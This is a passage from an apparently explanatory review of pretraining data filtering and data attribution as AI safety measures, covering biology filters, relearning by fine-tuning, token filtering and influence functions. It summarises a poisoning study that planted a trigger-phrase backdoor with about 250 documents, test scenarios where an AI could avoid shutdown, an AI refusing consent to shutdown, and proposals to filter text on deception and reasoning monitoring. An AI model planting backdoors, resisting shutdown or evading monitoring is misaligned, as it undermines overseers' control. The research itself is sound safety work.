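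The researchers compared masking against two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and the environment, where most of the remaining biology was likely to be. All models trained for the same number of steps, so the models given filtered data trained on more text about other subjects.

To make the losses easier to interpret, the researchers trained unfiltered models of four sizes and fitted a curve relating loss to computing power. The table shows how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss, as a percentage of what the 254-million-parameter model used.

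| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | 4% | 33% | 115% |
| Selective gradient masking | 1% | 62% | 95% |

Removing the related subjects made little further difference to what the model learned about biology, but it greatly reduced what the model learned about those subjects. By this measure, the weakly filtered model had learned very little biology from articles with other labels. Masking removed more biology than the strict filter and preserved more of the related knowledge, but it reduced performance on general subjects by about as much as a 5% cut in computing power would.

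Another test measured how easily the models could learn biology afterwards. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million tokens of biology text to reach the unfiltered model's loss, while the strictly filtered and masked models each needed 92 million. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method applied after training, needed only 13 million. This suggests that RMU had mostly hidden the knowledge, whereas the other models largely lacked it. An experiment that removed military knowledge gave a similar ranking of masking and the two filters.

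These models were too small to test meaningfully for dangerous skills, so the results are based on how well they predict text. Shilov and colleagues caution that the low biology figures for filtering may not apply to advanced models, which could learn from very few missed examples. Dangerous text probably also makes up much less than 4% of a real collection.

### Random labelling errors

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested the effect of wrong labels on a filter that removed medical text. It removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels for 11% of tokens, and they made it worse by flipping some of its decisions at random. If a is the classifier's accuracy and r is the share of decisions flipped, the new error rate is:

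error = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

The filter's accuracy was 0.89, so flipping one decision in ten raises its error rate from 11% to about 19%. The reference labels were imperfect, so these figures do not give the exact share of medical text that reached the model.

For each error rate, the researchers trained models with up to 521 million parameters and measured the slowdown, or how many times more computing power a filtered model needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on medical text. The slowdown fell roughly as a power law:

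slowdown = c × error⁻ᵏ

Here c and k are positive constants, so doubling the error rate divides the slowdown by 2ᵏ, whether the rate rises from 10% to 20% or from 20% to 40%. A small increase in errors therefore reduces the slowdown most when the filter is already accurate.

Random flips both let medical tokens through and remove harmless ones, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the lost effectiveness came from missed text. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tested the two errors separately in fine-tuning. It used a method that adds a special prompt to training examples of unwanted behaviour, so that the model associates the behaviour with the prompt. When 5% of these examples lacked the prompt, the behaviour appeared in other situations about 7 percentage points more often. When 50% lacked it, the increase was about 37 points. Adding the prompt to harmless examples by mistake made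 little difference. Although this wasn't pretraining, the result suggests that missed examples are the more serious error when the goal is to prevent a behaviour.

Rathi and Radford propose compensating for a poor classifier by lowering its threshold until it catches nearly all medical text, even if it also removes a lot of harmless text. They argue that a large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what is left. To test this, they varied the share of tokens removed and trained models of increasing size. With enough computing power, stricter filters gave a better balance between removing medical knowledge and keeping other knowledge. At any given model size, however, stricter filters also made the model worse at other subjects.

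This test used the best classifier at different thresholds, so it is only indirect evidence about poor classifiers. A classifier that doesn't recognise one kind of medical text may miss it even at a very low threshold. The remedy also depends on large models learning well from little text, and the same ability could help them learn from the medical text that the classifier missed.

### Missed text and model size

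The training sets of larger models are usually larger, so a filter with the same recall lets through more text. The amount is:

missed tokens = total tokens × target share × (1 − recall)

If the training set grows twentyfold, a filter with 98% recall must improve to 99.9% to keep the number of missed tokens the same. Developers need this improvement only if what a model learns from the missed tokens depends on their number rather than their share of the training data.

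When an attacker plants documents in training data to give a model a hidden behaviour, the number of documents matters more than their share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. In their main experiments, the planted documents were meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every model size, while 100 were not. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest models and only 0.00016% for the largest.

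Shilov and colleagues take this to mean that larger models need more accurate filters. But the same number of documents may not be enough to teach a model ordinary knowledge. All the planted documents taught the same simple response, whereas a subject such as virology consists of thousands of facts and methods, and each document the filter misses may contain only a few of them. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours require more documents. They also planted another behaviour, switching from English to German, and found that further training on clean text slowly weakened it.

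Teaching a model a set of facts seems to take much more text than teaching it a simple response to a phrase. Bordt and Pawelczyk needed about 26 million tokens of paraphrases to teach a model to correctly answer a quarter of the questions about four short texts, whereas the 250 planted documents that taught the response to a phrase contained about 420,000 tokens. The studies differ in too many ways for a precise comparison.

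A model can use related knowledge to understand a biology document that the filter missed, while ordinary text teaches it nothing about an arbitrary trigger phrase. A larger model knows more chemistry and medicine, so it might learn more from the same document. The PaLM results point in this direction, since removing translations harmed the larger model less.

Rathi and Radford's main result seems to show the opposite, because filtering became more effective as their models grew to 1.8 billion parameters. But they measured effectiveness against unfiltered models of the same size. A larger filtered model can fall further behind its unfiltered counterpart and still learn more about the forbidden subject than a smaller filtered model.

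A simple calculation shows how. Suppose that loss on medical text falls with computing power C as follows:

unfiltered loss = A × C⁻ᵃ

filtered loss = B × C⁻ᵇ

Here A, B, a and b are positive constants, and b is smaller than a because the filtered model improves more slowly. Let E be the computing power at which an unfiltered model reaches the same loss as the filtered one. Setting the two losses equal gives:

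E = (A / B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a)

If b is half of a, then E grows with the square root of C. Using 100 times as much computing power then gives the filtered model 10 times the effective training in medicine. The slowdown, C / E, also grows tenfold, so the filter looks more effective even though the model knows more medicine. Rathi and Radford report that their filtered models improved at medical text more slowly than unfiltered ones as they grew, which is consistent with this pattern.

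Rathi and Radford's results are still some evidence that a model can't learn a whole subject from a small fixed number of documents. The training set grew about thirtyfold between their smallest and largest models, and at a fixed recall the missed medical text would have grown just as much. Even so, the largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much more capable models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that get through. They recommend tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

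A direct test would keep the number of missed documents about a real subject constant while increasing the model's size and the amount of other training data. *DETER* (November 2026) combines filtering with training steps that suppress medical knowledge. It used models with up to about one billion parameters and did not systematically vary the classifier's accuracy. The paper notes that the model can still learn from any medical documents the filter misses.

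## Models trained from scratch on safety-filtered text

Researchers can measure what a safety filter achieves by training a model from scratch on the filtered text and testing it for the knowledge they wanted to keep out, even though nobody knows exactly how much dangerous text a real filter misses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes such filtering as an effective way to limit dangerous knowledge, but warns that experiments on it can be expensive, error-prone and slow.

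### Removing dangerous biology

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, aiming to keep them from learning biology that could help somebody make a weapon. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and a 50-billion-token midtraining mixture that included many scientific papers. As a safe proxy for knowledge of weapons, the researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on subjects such as viral genetics that are close to weapons work but not dangerous in themselves.

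Their filter works as follows:

1. Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, reads 15,231 research papers on these subjects and lists scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text.
2. The same model checks that each term is relevant to biological risk. The researchers drop terms that are too common in general biology papers, which leaves a blocklist of 6,178.
3. A program flags every training document that contains at least two of the terms.
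4. The strong filter deletes all flagged documents. The weak filter does the same for the web text, but in midtraining a classifier reviews the flagged documents and deletes only those that score above a threshold.

The strong filter deleted 8.4% of the web documents and 9.4% of the midtraining documents. The weak filter deleted 5.0% of the midtraining documents. Building and running the filters took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

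The blocklist is the filter from the earlier example, with 98% recall and 44% precision. Its recall on web text may be lower than 98%. The labelled sample consisted mostly of research papers from the collection that had supplied the blocklist's terms, along with versions rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. The only web pages about dangerous biology in the sample were ones the blocklist had already flagged, so the measured recall doesn't account for any it missed.

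The table gives accuracy in per cent. Random guessing would score 25% on the WMDP-Bio questions.

| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.8 | 41.2 | 39.9 |
| Questions that models can guess from the options | 73.3 | 56.8 | 49.1 |
| Remaining questions | 43.2 | 33.9 | 34.7 |
| Questions asked without showing the options | 36.3 | 26.8 | 24.4 |
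| MMLU | 44.9 | 44.8 | 43.2 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 57.9 | 55.5 |

Both filters greatly reduced the WMDP-Bio scores and had little effect on the general tests. But the filtered models still scored about 40% on the full test, well above chance.

### How multiple-choice shortcuts inflate scores

Part of that 40% comes from how the test is written. A program that always picked the longest answer would score 46% on WMDP-Bio. O'Brien and colleagues also gave three other language models the answer options without the questions, and the models scored between 50% and 55%. All three got the same 405 questions right, almost a third of the test.

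One of these questions asks what the enzyme RNA-dependent RNA polymerase does in influenza viruses. Only one option describes an enzyme that copies RNA from RNA, and that option is also the longest. A model could choose it by its length or by matching it to the enzyme's name, without knowing anything about influenza.

The researchers therefore reported two stricter scores, one that leaves out the 405 guessable questions and one that uses 1,076 questions that make sense without answer options. For the second score, a program calculates the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers, adjusted for length, without showing the model the options together. The most probable answer counts as the model's choice.

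Leaving out the guessable questions made less difference than hiding the answer options. The strongly filtered model kept 54% of the unfiltered model's lead over random guessing on the full test, 53% without the guessable questions, and none when the options were hidden. The filtered model therefore seems to have got much of what it still answered correctly by comparing options. But the unfiltered model scored only 36% without the options, so this version of the test may be too hard to detect small amounts of knowledge.

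A filtered model could also score badly because the filter removed exam-style text and left the model unfamiliar with multiple-choice questions. To check this, the researchers trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on another 98,764 multiple-choice questions on other subjects. Both improved by about two points on the harder biology questions, and the gap between them remained about ten points, so unfamiliarity with the format did not cause the low scores.

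### Anthropic's experiment

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic. The researchers removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained pairs of models, one on filtered documents and the other on an equal number of unfiltered documents.

Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance and filtering removed 2.9 of those points. The filtered model kept two thirds of that margin, a larger share than in the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues. Some of the remaining margin may come from questions that models can guess from the options without knowing about weapons, but Anthropic did not report separate scores for those questions. Scores for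 general knowledge, natural science, code and prose did not fall significantly.

Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's test results can be a poor guide to its value as a filter. They compared six methods on documents that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written in answer to harmless and dangerous questions. Giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet written rules about what to flag scored highest, with an F1 of 0.96 (F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1). A small model they fine-tuned for the task scored 0.94.

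Running Claude on the whole training set would have cost too much, so the researchers combined it with a small model. But the combined filter slightly raised the score on weapons questions. The small model worked better alone, probably because real web pages differ from the artificial documents in the test. A developer who measures a filter's recall only on artificial documents could badly underestimate how much dangerous text remains.

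### Filtering tokens instead of documents

When a page contains one dangerous paragraph, a document filter must either delete the whole page or keep the paragraph with it. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens, citing the French phrases in GPT-2's English training pages as an example of the problem.

Two versions of token filtering were tested on medical text. Loss masking lets the model read medical tokens but never trains it to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model cannot read it either. Removal prevents the model from learning about medical terms from their context, but it leaves gaps in sentences.

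Researchers trained 521-million-parameter models with filters that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At the same loss on medical text, models trained with token filtering were better at predicting biology text, a related subject the researchers wanted the models to keep learning.

The difference was much larger at 1.8 billion parameters, where document filtering slowed the learning of medicine about 30-fold and token removal over 7,000-fold, measured in computing power. The second figure is probably less precise, because an unfiltered model with 7,000 times less computing power would fall outside the range tested. The smallest model in the study used roughly 900 times less than the largest.

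A high loss can make a model seem less capable than it is, as with the Spanish stories, so Rathi and Radford also asked their largest models common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the answers. Token filtering made the answers at least ten times less correct. One answer called bone cysts a type of bacteria. Document filtering had a smaller effect. On instructions unrelated to medicine, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one.

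### Teaching a model what the filter removed

Anyone can download an open-weight model and fine-tune it on the subject that was filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues simulated this by fine-tuning their models for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens on the WMDP-Bio research papers, some of which had supplied the test questions. The filtered models relearned the material slowly enough that the researchers describe them as resistant throughout the run. The researchers estimate that this was more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand.

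One study compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity when it processes a forbidden subject. Circuit breaking soon failed when the researchers fine-tuned the model, even on ordinary Wikipedia articles. This suggests that it had blocked the knowledge without removing it. Fine-tuning the filtered models on the same articles did not improve their biology scores.

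Overcoming this resistance is fairly cheap, however. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such fine-tuning run would cost about $50 in computing time. O'Brien and colleagues argue that suitable text would be harder to obtain than the money for computation, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to produce. But the papers they used for fine-tuning came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research. The protection depends on how hard it is to find and select the text, and this may be much harder for genuine weapons work than for the subjects in this test.

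*DETER*, by Glarou and Jaggi, describes a way to make relearning slower. Besides filtering out medical documents, the developer uses some of them to train the model to predict medical text badly. In simplified form, the two kinds of training step are:

ordinary step: new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss on permitted text

suppression step: new weights = old weights + c × η × gradient of the loss on medical text

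Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each change, and c sets the strength of the suppression. The minus sign makes the model better at predicting permitted text, and the plus sign makes it worse at predicting medical text. Glarou and Jaggi took one suppression step after every 50 ordinary ones. They set c to 3 for the largest model and 5 for the others.

They then fine-tuned each model on PubMed text until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. The table shows how many tokens this took. Here they applied RMU, the unlearning method from the Wikipedia experiments, to models already trained on filtered text.

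| Parameters | Document filtering | RMU after filtering | Token filtering | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 170,000 | 160,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 170,000 | 180,000 | 470,000 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 160,000 | 180,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 150,000 | 230,000 | 2,090,000 |

For the largest model, relearning took about 20 times as much training after suppression as after document filtering alone. Suppression also made the model somewhat worse at biology questions than filtering alone did, but had little effect on general subjects.

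Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining, and the 100,000 tokens for document filtering is about the length of one book. A book cannot teach a model all of medicine, so much of the improvement probably came from adapting to the style of research papers. The results on medical questions are a better guide to medical knowledge. When fine-tuning ended, the suppressed model still did worse on these questions than the document-filtered model, but by then the token-filtered model was behind the document-filtered model by about the same amount.

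Maiwald and colleagues tested whether filtering can prevent misuse of protein language models, which learn to predict missing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, in a protein's sequence. These models can help design medicines, but could also help somebody design a dangerous virus. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models, as Rathi and Radford had found for medicine. But fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing time.

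### Dangerous information in the prompt

A filtered model can also use information that a user puts in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. They asked the models each question with and without the abstract. When the abstract was in the prompt, the filtered models and the unfiltered model all did well.

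The test shows that a filtered model can find a fact in a technical passage it is given. This matters for models that can search the web, because they can find text that a developer removed from the training data. However, the questions were meant to be easy for a non-expert with the abstract at hand, so the test doesn't show that a filtered model can use such facts to plan an experiment or correct a failed one. Somebody who already has the passage could also read it without the model's help.

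Filtering did not stop the models from using the abstracts, but circuit breaking made them much worse at it. None of the safeguard combinations worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract.

### Where the remaining ability comes from

Even without relevant information in the prompt, a model trained on filtered text could answer a dangerous question correctly because the filter missed relevant text, because the model worked out the answer from science the filter was meant to keep, or because it guessed correctly. The filter has failed only in the first case.

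Comparing filters of different strictness is one way to test whether missed text affects a model. The strong filter deleted nearly twice as many midtraining documents as the weak one, yet the two resulting models scored within a point of each other on the harder multiple-choice questions. The extra documents that the weak filter let through therefore contributed little to these scores. But this comparison cannot measure the effect of pages with fewer than two blocklist terms, because both models trained on them. Measuring that effect would require training another model without the pages that a completely different filter catches.

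The protein experiments give clearer evidence that a model can learn about a filtered-out subject from the remaining data. Maiwald and colleagues used a species database to identify viral proteins, so they missed far fewer than a text classifier would. They had the models predict how mutations affect proteins and compared the predictions with laboratory measurements. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the correlation between predictions and measurements for viral proteins rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered models and by 0.071 in the filtered ones.

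The filtered models therefore gained about 36% as much from increased size, with a plausible range of 13% to 60%, although they had trained on no proteins labelled as viral. They could not have achieved this gain by exploiting multiple-choice options. This version of the data still contained non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones, and some of the gain may have come from them.

*No Safe Dose* (2026) reports a similar pattern in image generators. Models trained without any images labelled as unsafe still produced some unsafe images. The researchers rebuilt the training set using stricter and different definitions of "safe" and trained again from scratch, but the new models still produced unsafe images. Unsafe images that the filter missed are therefore unlikely to explain the result. A model may be able to combine parts of harmless images into an unsafe one.

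The best evidence that test-taking skill can raise biology scores comes from a failed attempt to strengthen the biology filter. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the research papers with false details and added the results to midtraining. They expected this to make the models harder to retrain, but the models' biology scores rose on most tests. False facts should not teach a model the right answers. The researchers suspect that the models picked up vocabulary and associations that helped them guess. The models may instead have learned some true facts, since one set of rewritten papers left elementary biology unchanged.

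An attack on the models' internal activity also suggests that the filtered models were guessing. O'Brien and colleagues searched for small changes to this activity that would make a model answer correctly. The changes raised the filtered models' scores when the options were visible but not when they were hidden. If the attack had uncovered knowledge, both scores should have risen.

Open-ended questions would distinguish between the explanations better, because they have no answer options to choose from. Researchers could ask for arbitrary details that a model cannot work out from general science, such as a measured value from one experiment. If a filtered model often gave such details correctly, it must have trained on text that the filter missed. Rathi and Radford used open-ended health questions, but these covered everyday medicine, where many facts also appear in text about other subjects.

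### Knowledge and dispositions

The experiments so far test what a model knows. Developers also filter text to change how a model tends to behave, such as whether it insults people or agrees to harmful requests. The evidence is much less favourable to this use of filtering, as in the study where adding 4chan posts made it easier to train a model not to be toxic.

O'Brien and colleagues examined two models with 1.7 billion parameters that Maini and colleagues had trained in 2025. Maini and colleagues had trained both to follow instructions but had filtered toxic and harmful text out of only one model's training data. O'Brien and colleagues tried several ways to make the models comply with harmful requests, including putting examples of compliance in the prompt and fine-tuning the models on 3,900 harmful requests and answers. GPT-4o graded the models' responses to 250 other requests.

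The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the unfiltered one, and was much more vulnerable to examples in the prompt. Circuit breaking protected both models fairly well.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove precise scientific knowledge from a model because that knowledge comes from a small part of the training data. They suggest that a model can still learn from ordinary text to agree to requests or insult people, because neither takes special knowledge. For example, text with the abuse filtered out still contains many conversations in which one person does what another asks.

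This explanation fits the results, but the experiments do not test it directly. The biology models were four times as large as Maini and colleagues' models and were not trained to follow instructions, and the two sets of models learned from different data. A better test would start with the same training set, remove one kind of text for one model and the other kind for another, and use the same attacks on both.

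### Text about misaligned AI

Some researchers worry that a model may learn to behave badly from stories and articles in which AI systems deceive people or seek power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about AI. Their unfiltered model used the same 500-billion-token pretraining run as the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

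For one model, a blocklist removed most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of other nonhuman intelligent beings, which cut 9.3% of the pretraining documents. Two other models trained on the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents amounting to about 1% of the training text. These documents described AI systems behaving badly for one model and behaving well in similar situations for the other.

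The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with a good and a bad course of action. Claude Opus 4.5 had written the scenarios based on articles and textbooks about AI safety. The artificial documents covered only the situations from articles, so the textbook scenarios test whether the effect extends to new ones. The table shows the share of bad choices.

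| Training text | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

Removing the text helped, but adding good examples helped far more, and doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone. The filtered model still made the bad choice 31% of the time, but this does not mean that it had kept a tendency learned from the deleted text. A model that chose at random would make the bad choice half the time, and the researchers had designed the bad options to be attractive, for example by letting the AI avoid a shutdown. A model could also learn to value survival or power from stories about people.

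The differences persisted after the researchers trained all the models to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the unfiltered model made the bad choice 34% of the time, while the model with good examples in its training data did so 9% of the time. The model trained on stories of bad behaviour now did better than the unfiltered one, a reversal like the one in the 4chan study.

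The researchers trained only one model of each kind, and choosing between two described actions is much simpler than carrying out a long task. Adding good examples also lowered average scores on general tests by two to four points. But the experiment is good evidence that developers can change a disposition more by adding text than by removing it.

Filtering could still be useful for text that gives an AI system practical knowledge about avoiding oversight. Chen and colleagues propose removing research papers that describe effective strategies for deception or sabotage. Tice and colleagues make a similar suggestion about detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning. Neither study tested its proposal. Because this filtering would aim to limit what the model knows, the results on biology may be a better guide to its effect than the results on stories about AI.

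### Whether a model must know harmful material to refuse it

A common objection to safety filtering is that a model has to understand dangerous material to recognise and refuse requests for it. The filtered model from Maini and colleagues was highly vulnerable, which supports this objection. The good examples that Tice and colleagues added also support it to some extent, because many of them describe an AI considering a harmful action before rejecting it. The model trained without most discussion of AI had few descriptions of such decisions in its training data.

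Rathi and Radford tested the objection for medicine. They trained their 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse health questions but answer ordinary requests, then tested them on new examples of both. The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

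The researchers say token removal works because it leaves medical words unfamiliar to the model, which can then learn to refuse medical questions simply by recognising unfamiliar words. Toxic language is harder to recognise this way because most of its words also occur in harmless text. Document filtering leaves some medical words in pages about other subjects, which may make the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar words less clear.

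Rathi and Radford also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity, and the results support this explanation. Classifiers trained on the filtered models distinguished medical from non-medical text almost as well as those trained on the unfiltered model, but they were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A filtered model may therefore be able to refuse a whole subject without understanding it, yet be unable to refuse only the dangerous questions within it. A developer needs that finer distinction if the model is to explain how vaccines work but not how to make a virus more infectious.

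## Data attribution: finding the responsible texts and testing their removal

Filtering experiments remove a kind of text from the training data and measure what the model lacks without it. Data attribution starts with a behaviour, such as a correct answer or a habit of phrasing, and estimates which training texts produced it. Researchers have tested these estimates by removing the texts and retraining, mainly with small models and fine-tuning data. Removal has often changed the behaviour much less than they expected.

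### Influence functions

Nobody can measure counterfactual influence separately for billions of texts. An influence function estimates it from the finished model. For a training text z and a query q, meaning a prompt together with the answer of interest:

influence of z on q = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g(z) and g(q) are the gradients of the model's loss on z and q. H is the curvature matrix, which describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. Dividing the influence by the number of training texts gives the predicted rise in the loss on q after removing z and retraining. A positive influence means z helped the model produce the answer.

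In a simple example, a model has two weights, u and v, and ten training texts. Eight of the texts each have a target value for u, and the other two each have one for v. The loss on a text is half the squared distance between the weight and the target, so training moves each weight to the average of its targets. Averaged over all ten texts, the curvature of the loss is 0.8 for u and 0.2 for v, and the other entries of H are zero.

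Text A is one of the eight and text B is one of the two. Each has a target 1 above the average for its weight, so their gradients are (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The gradient at q is (−1, −1), which means that raising either weight would lower the loss on q. The scores are:

influence of A = (−1)(−1) / 0.8 = 1.25

influence of B = (−1)(−1) / 0.2 = 5

Without the curvature matrix, both texts would score 1. B scores higher because only one other text affects v, while seven others would keep u near its present value if A were removed. Dividing the scores by ten predicts that removing A should lower u by 0.125 and removing B should lower v by 0.5. Retraining without A would actually lower u by 0.143, and retraining without B would lower v by 1. The estimate is close for A but only half the true value for B, because the method assumes that removing a text makes a small change.

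### Approximations for large models

A model with seven billion weights would have a curvature matrix with about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made the calculation feasible for models with up to 52 billion parameters. They used an approximation called EK-FAC, which works as follows:

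1. Treat each layer separately, as if weights in different layers did not interact.
2. Describe the curvature of a layer with two much smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs.
3. Use these matrices to find the main directions in which the layer's weights can change, then measure the curvature along each direction.
4. Add a small constant to every curvature value, so that dividing by a value near zero does not produce enormous scores.

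For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, this means storing about 48 million numbers instead of 256 trillion.

Computing gradients for the whole training set takes about as much compute as pretraining, so Grosse and colleagues searched samples of about 10 million sequences, and computed each gradient once and used it for many queries. They also left out the attention layers.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) extends the search to the complete pretraining set of an eight-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens. The method stores a compressed gradient for each of the 365 million training passages, so researchers can compare a new query with all of them.

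### What influential texts contain

Grosse and colleagues found that influence can vary greatly from token to token within a text. When their largest model named George Washington as the first American president, one influential text was about Thanksgiving proclamations, and its influence came largely from the places where the model predicted Washington's name. Such findings led Rathi and Radford to filter tokens instead of whole documents. But a token's influence score doesn't measure the effect of deleting that token, because its gradient also depends on the surrounding text.

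Influence was concentrated in a relatively small number of sequences, though more than a handful. In a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. An influence score of 1 would mean that adding another copy of a sequence multiplied the answer's probability by about 2.7. No sequence reached a score of 1 for the eight queries whose distributions the researchers plotted, and scores above 0.1 were rare.

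The texts that most influenced larger models were also harder to recognise by their wording. One query was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For an 810-million-parameter model, the top texts shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the refusal but were about unrelated subjects, such as church history. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top texts included a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer wants its crew to stay, and a story about a man close to death in a desert. A filter for text about AI might catch the novel but would miss the desert story.

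In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) compared the texts that influence a model's factual answers with those that influence its mathematical reasoning. They scored five million pretraining documents by their influence on the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model.

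A search of the 500 most influential documents for each question found the answers to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model, sometimes in Spanish or Portuguese, and 30% for the larger model, which was asked more obscure questions. The answers to reasoning questions turned up only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one, although the sample contained worked steps for many of the arithmetic questions.

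The influential documents for reasoning questions often showed how to solve the problem. For questions about the slope of a line, documents with the formula or code to calculate it ranked in the top 100 for 16 of 20 questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others. Deleting documents that state an answer may therefore remove an obscure fact, but a model can still learn to calculate a slope from any document that teaches the method.

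The sample held only 2.5 billion tokens, so the researchers could have missed rare documents with more influence. They did not retrain the models without the documents they found. In a separate fine-tuning experiment, removing high-scoring examples lowered a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy significantly more than removing random ones.

### How well predictions match retraining

The usual test of an attribution method is the linear datamodeling score, which *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes. Researchers train models on many random subsets of the data and record how each model responds to a query. For each subset S, the method makes a prediction by adding up its scores:

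prediction for S = sum of the influence scores of the texts in S

The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the method's predictions and the actual results. A score of 1 means the method ranked the subsets in exactly the right order.

Adding up the scores of individual texts can misstate their combined effect when the texts duplicate each other. If two pages state the same fact, removing either one may change nothing, while removing both makes the model lose the fact. Each page would then score zero, although the two together have a large effect. In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) warn that document scores do not add up to the effect of a group. They also point out that removing a text, giving it less weight and replacing it with another are different changes, so an estimate for one may not hold for the others.

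Testing single deletions is difficult because each effect is small. In an experiment described in *LoRIF* (2026), researchers trained a small version of GPT-2 on only 1,024 sequences, leaving out one of 50 randomly chosen sequences at a time. They still had to average over several training runs to reduce random differences. Instead of retraining their large models, Grosse and colleagues compared their scores with the effect of adjusting a finished model to fit one more text while keeping it close to its original state.

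*DATE-LM* (Jiao, 2025) reports that no attribution method was best at all three of its benchmark tasks, which were data selection, toxicity filtering and fact tracing. The results also depended on how researchers designed each test.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, investigated why attribution methods fail. They fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents taught each fact. When one document taught a fact, a gradient-based method called TRAK ranked it first about 90% of the time. When 50 differently worded documents taught the same fact, TRAK put fewer than 10% of them in its top 50. The figure for EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. Keyword search did well throughout, helped by the distinctive names in the invented facts.

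One cause was that the evidence in a document sat in a few tokens, and the standard methods averaged it with everything else. The usual loss function made this worse. If the model assigns probability p to the correct next token, then:

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the log-odds loss

A model that has learned a fact well might predict its key word with a probability of 0.99. The gradient of the usual loss for that word is then only a hundredth of the log-odds gradient, so the words the model predicts most confidently contribute least to the attribution. Switching to the log-odds loss moved one relevant document from 1,499th place out of 1,500 to 12th.

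The researchers tested this correction on another benchmark by removing the top-ranked documents and retraining the model. When they removed the most documents, the correction increased the drop in factual accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK. For EK-FAC, the drop increased from 30% to 46% when they combined the correction with counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. A behaviour can therefore persist after removal because the attribution method ranked the wrong texts highest.

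### A removal test in pretraining

The most direct test in pretraining concerns toxicity. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) trained a 160-million-parameter model on one billion tokens of web text. They used EK-FAC to score every training example for its influence on toxic answers, removed the highest-scoring ones and retrained the model from scratch.

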